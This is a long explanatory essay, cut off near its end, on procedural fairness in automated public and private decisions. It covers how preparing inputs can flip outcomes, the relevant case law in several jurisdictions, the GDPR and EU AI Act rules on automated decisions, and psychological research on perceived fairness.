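# Procedural fairness in automated decisions: what it requires and how inconsistent inputs can breach it

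## What procedural fairness means and how a case becomes an input

Procedural fairness is fairness in how someone reaches a decision, whether or not the decision is right. An official who settles a benefit claim by tossing a coin has used an unfair process, even if the claimant qualifies and happens to get paid. A fair process can also lead to a wrong result, as when an official reads every document and hears the claimant out but misjudges a disputed fact.

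Lawyers mostly use the term "procedural fairness" narrowly. In England and other common-law countries, it mainly covers two old rules: the person must know the case against them and have a chance to answer it, and the decision-maker must be unbiased. Due process, the United States constitutional guarantee, overlaps with this. Psychologists and philosophers tend to use the term more broadly, for a process that also uses accurate information, treats like cases alike and lets people challenge and correct mistakes. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal made consistency and accuracy two of his criteria for a fair procedure. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* connects such protections with bureaucracy, which arose partly as a remedy for officials who decided inconsistently.

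According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the philosopher John Rawls described pure procedural justice, in which a just outcome is whatever a just process produces, even if nobody can specify the right outcome independently. A fair lottery is an example. Most benefit claims are different, because the claimant either meets the conditions or doesn't. But some conditions are loose enough that two careful officials could apply them differently, and in those cases a good process is most of what a claimant can ask for.

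Much of the disagreement over inconsistent inputs arises because people have different senses of procedural fairness in mind. Suppose an agency stops a woman's benefit because its software measured her income over one month, when a three-month average would have kept her eligible. The agency notified her by letter, and an impartial officer read her objections. The agency may have done everything that fairness in the narrow sense requires, but she still has a complaint in the broad sense, because she would have kept the benefit under an equally sensible method.

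### Automated decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or substantially shapes before an official signs it. Official definitions vary. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that support an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision, and it counts scores, recommendations and summaries that the officer sees. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) also includes software that produces a preliminary assessment or matches data to establish facts. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, limits the term to decisions that software makes alone and that have significant effects.

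The wide meaning is more useful for a study of inputs, because a program can determine the outcome of a family's claim even if it only shows an officer a flag that the family has left the country. The Canadian guide excludes software that only applies a published formula or a clear legal limit, such as a minimum age of 18, but that software belongs in the study too because its results depend on the figures people enter.

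Software can get its decision rule in different ways. Programmers may write an existing policy into code. A machine-learning system may learn to imitate past human judgments, as essay-grading programs do, or learn from past outcomes which facts predict a result such as loan repayment. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* accepts that, for policies written into code, a computer applies the same scheme the same way every time. But in each case the software applies its rule to a record of the person, which people or other programs must first assemble.

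### From a person's circumstances to an input

Input preparation, also called preprocessing, is every step that turns a person's circumstances and documents into what the system reads. Each step involves a choice, but often nobody notices it because a default setting determines the result.

The first step in turning a case into an input is collecting records. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began checking Child Benefit claims nationally against Home Office travel records to find people who had been abroad for more than eight weeks, which normally ends entitlement. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it paused the exercise in October, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The records included airline bookings that passengers never used, such as that of a family whose child had a seizure at the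 departure gate, reported in The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. According to HMRC's corrected figures, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), about 13,700 claimants were eligible after all, 9,600 were ineligible and some 500 cases were still open.

An earlier pilot, which checked payroll tax data, had gone better. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (HMRC later corrected the headline figure) attributes the wrongful stoppages to the national version dropping that check from its early stages. Both versions used the same eight-week condition. HMRC has since moved employment checks to the start of the process.

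The next step is to match each record to a person. Spellings vary, people marry and move house, and clerks swap the day and month in a date of birth, so software often accepts near matches, a technique known as fuzzy matching. A loose setting can attach a stranger's wages to the claimant, while a strict one can miss a payslip that is hers.

Someone also has to choose the period over which income is counted. A person paid every four weeks gets thirteen payments a year, so two fall in one calendar month and her income for that month appears to double.

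Records also have gaps, and many systems need a value in every field. Imputation means filling in missing data with estimated values, such as the average for similar people, the last known figure, or zero. Leaving a gap unfilled can have the same effect. Civil Service World describes problem cases that include Northern Ireland residents who came home through airports in the Republic of Ireland. Their return journeys were missing from the records, so the data suggested that they had left and not come back.

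Sorting into categories loses information in a different way. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a system for deciding who gets a state-provided caregiver, which had a field for foot problems. An assessor who visited one person recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The entry was literally true, and a human reading the whole file would have understood it, but the software had only that field.

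Asylum interview transcripts in the UK can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, has piloted a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) that summarises them for the official who decides the case. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists checked every summary before use and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. A spot check found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool. But the pilot was small, with 334 logged cases against 95 in the comparison group, and because the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, the comparison cannot show how those would have affected decisions. The tool went live in April 2026, and officials must still read all the evidence, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

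The last step in turning a case into an input is choosing its format. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) wrote the same records, such as four numbers about a blood donor, as a bare row, a list, a set of sentences and a table. Every model they tested changed some of its answers when only the layout changed.

Preparing one person's file is separate from preparing the historical records from which a machine-learning model learns, which developers also collect, clean, fill and categorise. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) follows developers' choices from the first statement of the problem through data collection and preprocessing to the finished system, and stresses that many of them can change how the model behaves. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes running the combinations of preprocessing choices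 and measuring the performance and fairness of each resulting system. A different choice in preparing the historical records produces a different model, which may decide differently about a person whose own file has not changed (predictive multiplicity is the term for equally accurate models that disagree about the same person). Preparing her own file differently changes the model's input but not the model. A claimant looking for a fault can spot a flight she never took in her own file, but she cannot see from it how developers filled the blanks in thousands of other people's records.

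### Arbitrary variation and the flip rate

Arbitrary variation is a change in the decision that comes from something with no bearing on the merits of the case. To state this for input preparation, call the person's case $x$. A preparation $t$ turns the case into an input $t(x)$, and a fixed decision rule $f$ turns the input into a decision $f(t(x))$. A defensible alternative is another way of preparing the same input that has as good a justification as the one in use. Let $T$ be the set of these, including the one in use. The decision on $x$ is unstable if

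$$f(t(x)) \neq f(t'(x)) \quad \text{for some } t, t' \in T.$$

The rule and the person are the same on both sides, so the difference comes only from the preparation. If the members of $T$ are all equally defensible, the difference is arbitrary.

The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes when only the input preparation changes. For example, four people could claim a benefit for those with a monthly income below £1,000, and there could be three ways of working out that income.

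| Claimant | Latest month | Three-month average | Twelve-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £700: grant | £700: grant | £1,050: refuse |
| B | £900: grant | £1,100: refuse | £1,100: refuse |
| C | £1,100: refuse | £900: grant | £900: grant |
| D | £1,500: refuse | £1,500: refuse | £1,500: refuse |

If the agency moves from the latest month to the three-month average, B loses the benefit and C gains it. Two of the four decisions change, a flip rate of 50%, but the agency still grants two claims, so the total would not show the change. Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. For every model, about a third or more of the decisions on single records changed under at least one rewrite that kept the information intact, while overall accuracy changed by less than a point for some models and by at most seven for others.

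Adding the twelve-month average makes A's decision unstable too, so three out of four claimants now have an unstable decision. The share of unstable cases can only stay level or rise as $T$ grows, so it is important to know what a published figure counts. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models decide consumers' complaints against financial firms after rewriting each complaint in 36 styles. With one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about paying money 3.8% of the time. Across the same decisions, the 36 versions did not all get the same answer for 14.6% of complaints.

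Some systems also give different answers to the same input. Zhang and colleagues therefore send each request a second time unchanged, as a baseline for the answer changes they see when a request is rewritten. Without this baseline, randomness in the model would be mistaken for an effect of how the input was prepared.

A low flip rate does not show that decisions are good. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which uses the measure on language models that judge whether a text is biased, treats it as a measure of stability and not of correctness. Decisions never flip under a rule that refuses everybody, or when a coach always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes, an example from *When is automated decision making legitimate?* The chapter uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent and decisions that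 are arbitrary because there is no good reason for the criterion. The flip rate can detect inconsistency but not a bad criterion applied consistently.

### Deciding what belongs in T

The hard part is drawing up $T$, and the formula doesn't say how to do it. If the law behind the benefit in the table fixes the calendar month as the period, the two averages are errors and no decision is unstable. If the law refers only to "income", all three methods are defensible. And if the benefit is meant to relieve immediate hardship, one could argue that the latest month is the better measure, and that B should receive the benefit and C should not.

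Researchers face a similar problem when they analyse one dataset in many ways to see whether a finding survives. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that such exercises often treat choices as arbitrary when they are not. They ask whether there are grounds, before anyone sees the results, to expect two options to be practically equivalent or one to be better, or whether nobody can yet tell. A choice is truly arbitrary only if the options are equivalent, and where nobody can tell, they recommend treating the analysis as exploratory. They warn that five choices with two options each give 32 combinations, and if one option is better every time, only one combination (about 3%) is fully justified. In the same way, a critic who pads $T$ with poor alternatives can make almost any system look unstable. An agency can also insist that its own method is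 the only defensible one, which makes the flip rate zero by definition.

Whether an alternative is defensible can depend on the question. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the rows of tables and asked models to check claims about them. Row order does not matter for most claims, but it can determine whether a claim about which entry comes "first" is true, so they left such claims out of that test.

Priest had to make the same kind of judgment about language. Before the main test he classed vocabulary, grammar and politeness as irrelevant to the remedy, and the evidence cited and the severity of the harm as relevant. He asked for rewrites that preserved every fact, and two further language models then audited a sample. One flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, with little agreement about which ones. Decisions were nearly as unstable among the rewrites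 that passed the audit, so altered facts probably do not explain most of the instability he measured. Tone is harder to class than a date or an amount. When Priest rewrote complaints into one standard style, they became less emotional, and he points out that distress can indicate a vulnerable customer, whom some regulators expect firms to recognise. A rewrite can remove the distress and keep every date and amount. Whether that rewrite belongs in $T$ depends on whether the firm owes the customer anything because of the distress.

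## What courts and legislation require of a fair decision process

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body made its decision lawfully and leaves the merits to that body. If the woman who lost her benefit over a one-month income figure goes to court, the judge will not usually ask whether a three-month average would have been better. *AI and Public Law* (Lord Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers by a UK Supreme Court justice, describes the main English grounds for striking a decision down. Procedural impropriety is an error in the decision-making process, illegality means the body exceeded its legal powers, and irrationality means the decision fell outside the range of reasonable responses.

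A claimant who complains of inconsistency has a better chance of winning if she can argue that the procedure was unfair rather than that the decision was irrational. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013) the UK Supreme Court held that judges decide for themselves whether a procedure was fair. When they review a decision for irrationality, they leave officials a wide range of choice.

### Bias, notice and hearing

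Under the rule against bias, judges can set aside a sound decision because of the decision-maker's position. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, set aside rulings that the Lord Chancellor had made in favour of a canal company in which he held shares, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. Where the decision-maker has no such stake, English judges ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, a test from *Porter v Magill* (2001).

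An income calculator has no financial interests or personal loyalties. Sales points out that machine-learning systems can still become biased against some groups through their training data, and he quotes a wider definition of bias that includes any factor capable of distorting an objective judgment. A one-month income period is hard to fit even under that definition, because it helps some claimants and hurts others depending on when they are paid.

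The right to be heard usually starts with notice. In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1963), a police committee had sacked the chief constable of Brighton without telling him the charges or hearing his answer, and the House of Lords held the dismissal void. In *Doody* (1993), it considered in more detail what a person needs to know. Four men serving life sentences for murder wanted to learn how the Home Secretary had set the minimum period each must serve as punishment. The judges privately recommended a period, and the Home Secretary could depart from it. The House of Lords held that he had to tell each prisoner what the judges had recommended, let him make written representations before setting the period, and give reasons for any departure. Lord Mustill reasoned that people usually cannot make worthwhile representations without knowing what may count against them. He also stressed that the demands of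 fairness vary with the context and change over time.

English law still has no general duty to give reasons. According to Sales, the duty can come from a statute, from the judicial character of the decision, or from what fairness requires in the circumstances. Officials who had to give reasons at the time cannot ordinarily improve them once someone has challenged the decision, because even an honest official may start to rationalise. Sales would allow a little more leeway for automated decisions, since a system built for speed may not be able to produce reasons immediately. But he wants courts to scrutinise late explanations closely where the responsible official cannot personally account for the result.

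Canadian courts took a similar approach. In *Nicholson* (1978), an Ontario police board had dismissed a probationary constable, who had no statutory right to a hearing. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the board still owed him fairness, which meant telling him why and letting him respond, orally or in writing as the board chose. In *Baker* (1999), the same court set out how much procedure a person can expect. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had worked in Canada for eleven years without legal status and had four children there. She asked, on compassionate grounds, to apply for permanent residence from within Canada, and an immigration officer refused.

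The court listed five factors: how closely the decision resembles a court's; the statutory scheme, including whether there is an appeal; the importance of the decision to the person; any legitimate expectations the agency has created; and the procedure the agency has chosen. Applying them, the court held that Baker was owed reasons but not an oral hearing, and it accepted an officer's notes as the reasons. She still won, partly because the notes dwelt on her mental illness and the number of her children in a way that would make a reasonable observer suspect bias.

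Consistency between cases is not one of the *Baker* factors. The closest factor is legitimate expectations, since an agency that has promised a certain procedure may have to follow it, but the court held that the doctrine secures a procedure and never a particular result. A claimant could use it to insist on an interview that the agency's leaflet promises, but not on a three-month average.

Under English law, some faulty inputs can make a decision procedurally unfair. In *E v Home Secretary* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can do so if the true fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable, neither the claimant nor her advisers caused the mistake, and the mistake played a material part in the reasoning. A false travel record, like those in the Child Benefit checks, should qualify. But an income total that is correct for the month it covers contains no mistake of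 fact, even if that month is unrepresentative of the year.

### Due process and the price of an error

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the United States Constitution forbid federal and state governments to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts count a benefit as property if legislation entitles the person to it. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City's procedure for stopping welfare payments, which gave recipients seven days' notice and a chance to reply in writing, but a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting. Recipients had to receive notice with detailed reasons, a chance to present evidence orally and confront adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who explained the result and the evidence for it.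 They could also bring a lawyer.

Six years later the court declined to extend this to disability benefits. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) replaced the fixed list of protections with a balance of three considerations, which American courts still use:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive people of that interest, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
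- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Unlike welfare, disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the court thought people would usually suffer less from wrongly losing them. It also thought decisions based on doctors' reports were less likely to be wrong than those based on witnesses' credibility. The parties disagreed about how often the agency erred. The reversal rate was 58.6% for appealed decisions and 3.3% for all decisions.

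Invented figures can illustrate the balance. An agency proposes to stop payments of $800 a month because its software found two pay days in one month. An appeal takes five months, so a wrong termination withholds $4,000 from the claimant. She asks for one extra safeguard, a notice listing the pay dates and amounts the software used, with two weeks to reply before payments stop. Suppose 12 in every 100 such terminations are wrong and the notice would let claimants catch 8 of them. It would then prevent $32,000 of wrongful withholding per 100 cases. The notices and replies would cost the agency $40 a case, or $4,000. The agency would also pay two more weeks of benefit, about $370, to each of the 88 ineligible claimants, or roughly $32,600 in total if it never recovers the money.

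The safeguard would cost $36,600 and save $32,000, a narrow financial loss. *Goldberg* suggests that a court would look beyond money, because the justices gave more weight to an eligible family left with no income than to public money paid for too long to ineligible people. The result also depends heavily on the error rate. If 20 terminations in 100 were wrong and the notice caught 14 of them, it would save $56,000 and cost about $33,600. The agency, unlike the claimant, has the records needed to calculate that rate.

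The *Mathews* test has two limits when the problem is how inputs are prepared. First, the court said that it shapes procedure around "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a fault that affects only people paid every four weeks may carry little weight if the system handles everyone else correctly. Second, the test concerns *erroneous* deprivation. If the law leaves the income period open, a one-month figure and a three-month figure are both lawful, and a hearing has no error to correct. Lower courts have sometimes treated an unreliable method as a due process problem in itself, as a federal judge in Idaho did in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a case about Medicaid budgets.

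### Where consistency fits

The leading English case on inconsistency is *R (Gallaher) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018). The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition authority, was investigating price-fixing in tobacco, and several companies settled early in exchange for lower penalties. It assured one of them, TM Retail, that it would benefit if another company later won an appeal. When others appealed and won, the authority refunded TM Retail's penalty. Gallaher and Somerfield, which had settled without that assurance, asked for the same treatment. The UK Supreme Court ruled against them because the assurance had been a mistake, and the authority did not have to repeat the mistake for the sake of equality.

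According to Sales, the court's position is that equal treatment is generally desirable but is not a free-standing principle of administrative law. A claimant who says that an agency treated her differently from someone like her must therefore usually show irrationality, meaning that no reasonable authority could have made the decision. The classic test, from the 1947 *Wednesbury* case, is notoriously hard to meet.

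A more usable version of the irrationality test examines the reasoning behind a decision as well as its outcome. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the court quashed a cut in the fees paid to criminal defence lawyers. It held that reasoning can be irrational if it involves a serious logical or methodological error, or if no evidence supports an important step. An agency that cannot explain why it counts income over one month is more vulnerable to challenge under this test than under one that looks only at the outcome. The Court of Appeal relied on irrationality in *Johnson* (2020), a case about monthly pay and Universal Credit.

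*Gallaher* also requires a comparator, someone in a similar position whom the agency treated differently. If the agency applies its one-month rule to everybody, the claimant has no comparator, even though another method would have given her a better result. She has one only if the agency used different methods on similar people, for instance because two offices configured the software differently or an update changed the default.

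A claimant has a stronger case when she can rely on a published or internal policy. In *Mandalia* (2015), a student had to show that he had held a certain sum for 28 consecutive days, but he sent in bank statements covering only 22. The caseworker refused his application, although Home Office instructions told caseworkers to ask for missing statements in such cases. The Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful because he had a right to have his application decided under the policy. Sales says that this right comes from a principle related to legitimate expectations but distinct from them. The facts closely resemble an input problem, since the application was refused only because the file was incomplete. The student won because a written rule told caseworkers how to complete it. If an agency's method of preparing files exists only as a software setting, its claimants have no such rule to rely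 on.

English law also sets a limit on consistency. An authority with discretion must not "fetter" it, so it may have a policy but must be willing to hear why someone's case is different. In a phrase Sales quotes from a 1962 case, it may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". A claimant with unusual pay dates can reasonably argue that the officer should look past the monthly figure. If the statute gave the officer discretion, an officer who answers that the computer leaves no choice may be acting unlawfully.

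Canadian courts ask more of an agency that changes course. *Vavilov* (2019) concerned a man, born in Toronto to Russian spies, whose citizenship an official had cancelled. In that case the Supreme Court restated the law of reasonableness review. Officials need not follow earlier decisions as a court follows precedent, but people can expect like cases to be decided alike, whoever handles them. A decision-maker who departs from longstanding practice "bears the justificatory burden of explaining that departure in its reasons". The claimant need only show that the agency failed to justify the departure, not that it was absurd. But the burden depends on an established practice, and a departure is hard to detect when it results from a software supplier changing how records are matched.

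Australian judges can overturn a decision for "legal unreasonableness". In *Minister for Immigration v Li* (2013), a visa applicant asked a tribunal to wait while an assessing body corrected errors in its report on her skills. The tribunal refused and decided against her. The High Court overturned the decision because it lacked "an evident and intelligible justification". As in England, inconsistency is evidence that something may have gone wrong, but is not in itself a ground for overturning a decision. The case has some relevance to inputs, because the tribunal acted unreasonably by deciding when it knew that a corrected report was on its way.

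In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency that treats similar cases differently must give a legitimate reason. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency that changes its policy must show that it knows it is making a change and has good reasons for it, but it need not prove that the new policy is better.

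*Judulang v. Holder* (2011) comes closest to arbitrary variation in an input. Long-term residents facing deportation could ask for relief only if the ground on which officials had charged them had a close counterpart in another part of the statute. Two people with the same conviction could get different answers because officials had picked different grounds. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the policy down. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, compared it to flipping a coin and said that a rule about who may seek relief must bear some relation to the purposes of immigration law. Choosing the ground is a form of input preparation, and here that choice decided the outcome without any connection to the person's conduct or fitness to stay. Agencies can defend most averaging periods more easily, because even a crude measure of income is related to need.

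In *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), applicants for public housing complained that the authority, which received about 90,000 applications a year for some 10,000 places, had no discernible system for choosing among them. A federal appeals court held that due process requires selection by "ascertainable standards". If many people qualify equally under those standards, the authority may choose between them in another reasonable way, such as by lot or in order of application. Chance can therefore be an acceptable way to choose between equals when people know it is being used and everyone has the same odds. A family that loses a flat because a program misread the date on its form gets neither a standard it could look up nor a fair draw. *Holmes* arose on a motion to dismiss, so the court decided only that the applicants had a case to argue.

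### Where judicial review fits automated decisions badly

On its face, automation should make consistency easier to achieve. Sales counts consistency among its benefits because software can apply the same rules every time, whereas no official in an immigration or welfare department could check each of a huge number of decisions against all the others. He adds that systems can keep a good audit trail and are free of an official's passing moods, though bias can still enter through programming or training data.

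His argument holds for the decision rule, but inconsistently prepared files can still lead to inconsistent decisions. The audit trail will not show the problem unless it also covers how the files were prepared.

A claimant who suspects such a fault has few means of proving it in ordinary judicial review. The court usually works from written evidence, without hearing witnesses, and orders little disclosure of documents. It relies on the public body's duty of candour, which requires the body to explain the relevant facts fully, including those that hurt its case. The claimant must also apply promptly, and within three months at the latest, which leaves her little time to learn that a system exists, find an expert and work out what the software did with her payslips. Sales thinks that courts should be more willing to extend the deadline, admit expert evidence and allow cross-examination, and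 that the duty of candour should apply before a claim begins.

He identifies further difficulties:

- Judicial review is built around individual cases, while a fault in software can affect thousands of people in the same way. The Administrative Court has no formal process for examining together all the claims that arise from one algorithm.
- A claimant might have to prove that a whole system is flawed, which is much harder than proving one bad decision. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, Sales suggests making the authority explain how the system works and what results it produces, since the authority holds the information.
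- A ruling against one automated decision may cast doubt on years of earlier ones. He expects courts to need orders that give the authority time to put things right without scrapping a generally effective system.
- The statute may not allow a machine to decide at all. An official who must exercise a discretion cannot simply hand it to someone else, and Parliament will rarely have thought about software when it conferred the power.

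A version of the last problem arose in the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018). A tax officer used a template system to generate a letter to a man stating that a lump sum would clear his debt, including interest. When the tax office later claimed the interest, a majority of the Federal Court's appeal bench held that the letter did not record a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive it. The dissenting judge thought that people should be able to rely on information from a government computer.

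The lecture warns that in *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021) the Supreme Court limited challenges to government policies themselves. A court can strike a policy down if it is bound to produce unlawful decisions in a material and identifiable number of cases. The justices did not want judges to assess whether a scheme carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness, partly because courts are poorly equipped for the statistics involved. A flip rate, such as a finding that 15% of decisions would change under another sensible way of reading the documents, is a statistic of that sort. It may help show that the reasoning behind one decision was irrational, but on this approach it is not enough to make the system unlawful. Sales agrees that courts should be cautious here, though in a footnote he mentions the alternative of letting them refer questions about a system's code to a commission of experts.

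The lecture is not binding, but it is a useful guide to how a senior judge expects English law to develop. He thinks the existing grounds, applied case by case, will mostly be enough until Parliament legislates.

### Rules written for automated decisions

Unlike the courts, the best-known legislation singles out decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person normally has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require organisations to give "meaningful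 information about the logic involved" and to keep personal data accurate.

The word "solely" narrows the scope of Article 22, and two rulings of the EU Court of Justice have affected how much protection it gives people. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the scoring was itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that prepares an input for somebody else's decision can therefore come under Article 22 itself.

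*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation would be sufficient. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

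From an explanation of that kind, a claimant would learn that she would have qualified with £100 less income, but not necessarily that she would have qualified with the same income if the company had averaged it over three months. The ruling concerns the data and the procedure applied to it, so a court could read it as covering the averaging period, but the judges' example does not include such a change.

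The Dutch privacy regulator enforced the prohibition by fining Uber. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published in October 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, the EU's joint body of privacy regulators, the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently shut out drivers whose ratings stayed low. The regulator found that Uber had broken Article 22 and had not told drivers enough about the process. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed, so the fine is not final.

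The French regulator CNIL explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as solely automated because no human intervened, and that their effect was significant because a blocked driver can no longer take rides or earn money. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR. Only Meta has received a larger one, according to Stanciuc's *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (2026).

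The breach was the lack of human involvement and information. The regulator therefore did not need to find that any driver's rating was wrong, or that averaging the ratings differently would have let him keep driving. Article 22 protects a driver with an accurate rating as much as one whose rating was distorted by a few bad nights. It offers much less protection when a human reviewer relies on the same flawed rating, unless the review is a formality. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human checks in some fraud cases were little more than symbolic, and treated those decisions as automated.

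The EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. Under the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions based on the system's output even if an official signed the letter.

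The relevant high-risk uses are those in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. They include systems for deciding on public benefits, credit, jobs, education and asylum. Simple software that only executes rules written by people is generally not an AI system under the Act, so a simple calculator for working out a person's income would fall outside it.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the GDPR applies first and that Article 86 matters when a person cannot get an explanation under it. The consumer federation BEUC campaigned for the new right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. The article requires less, since an explanation of the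 "main elements" of a decision need not include how the organisation prepared the file.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date, 2 August 2026, did not change.

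Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it appears to have been in force since August. But it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which is postponed. An organisation that receives a request before December 2027 can therefore argue that its system does not yet legally count as high-risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then. The postponement also covers providers' duty to make high-risk systems accurate and robust.

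Existing systems may be exempt for longer. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Under this wording, a welfare agency that installed its system in 2025 and does not significantly change it could have until then to comply.

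The United Kingdom loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. The EU GDPR prohibits significant decisions that are solely automated, with some exceptions, while the UK version keeps a prohibition only for those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other data, an organisation can generally let software make significant decisions if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it.

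These safeguards resemble the common-law right to be heard, but they mostly apply after the decision. UK courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but do not have to follow them.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a Treasury Board instruction to federal departments, comes closest to regulating inputs. A department must assess a system's impact on a four-level scale, publish the assessment, give notice that it uses automation, and explain decisions to the people they affect. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Before launch, the department must test its data and model for unintended bias "and other factors that may unfairly impact the outcomes", and check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. A default setting that doubles the monthly income figure for some people is plausibly such a factor. The directive is internal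 policy, though, so a claimant may cite it as evidence of what a careful department would do but cannot sue on it as she could on a statute.

### Which rules bind private companies

Most of the doctrine in this section protects people only against the state. Due process restrains government, the Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, and *Baker* and *Vavilov* concern public decision-makers. Canada's directive applies only to federal departments. English courts will review a private body if it performs a public function, as they did with the City of London's takeover panel in *Datafin* (1987), but a bank that refuses a loan or a platform that drops a driver is not performing one.

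The data protection rules and the AI Act apply to both companies and public bodies, which is why Uber's drivers had a remedy despite having no constitutional right to a hearing. Quebec has a similar law. Since 2023, a company there that makes a decision solely by automated processing must tell the person and, on request, disclose the personal information it used and the main factors behind the decision. The person can have that information corrected and can put their case to a member of staff. In the United States, the duties are narrower and depend on the industry. Federal law requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, and credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for keeping their reports accurate.

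A government that buys software from a company keeps its constitutional duties, but the supplier may refuse to reveal its methods. Houston teachers faced this problem when they sued their school district over scores that a private firm had calculated with a secret formula.

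## What people count as a fair procedure

Judges compare a procedure with a legal standard, while psychologists study what people consider fair, mostly by varying procedures in experiments or by interviewing people who have dealt with police, courts and employers. Inconsistency is a weak ground for complaint in court, but consistency is on psychologists' best-known list of criteria for a fair procedure. People give it a lot of weight in some settings and almost none in others, and the difference seems to depend largely on whether they can see how others fared.

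### Control over the evidence and control over the decision

According to MacCoun's (2005) review, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, in the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker were the first to document systematically that people care about the process as well as the result. They distinguished two kinds of control in a dispute. Process control is influence over which evidence and arguments reach the decision-maker, and decision control is influence over the outcome. Two people who bargain keep both. In mediation, they give up some process control but can still refuse a settlement. In a trial where each side presents its own case, they keep process control but give up decision control. They give up both when an investigator gathers the facts and then decides.

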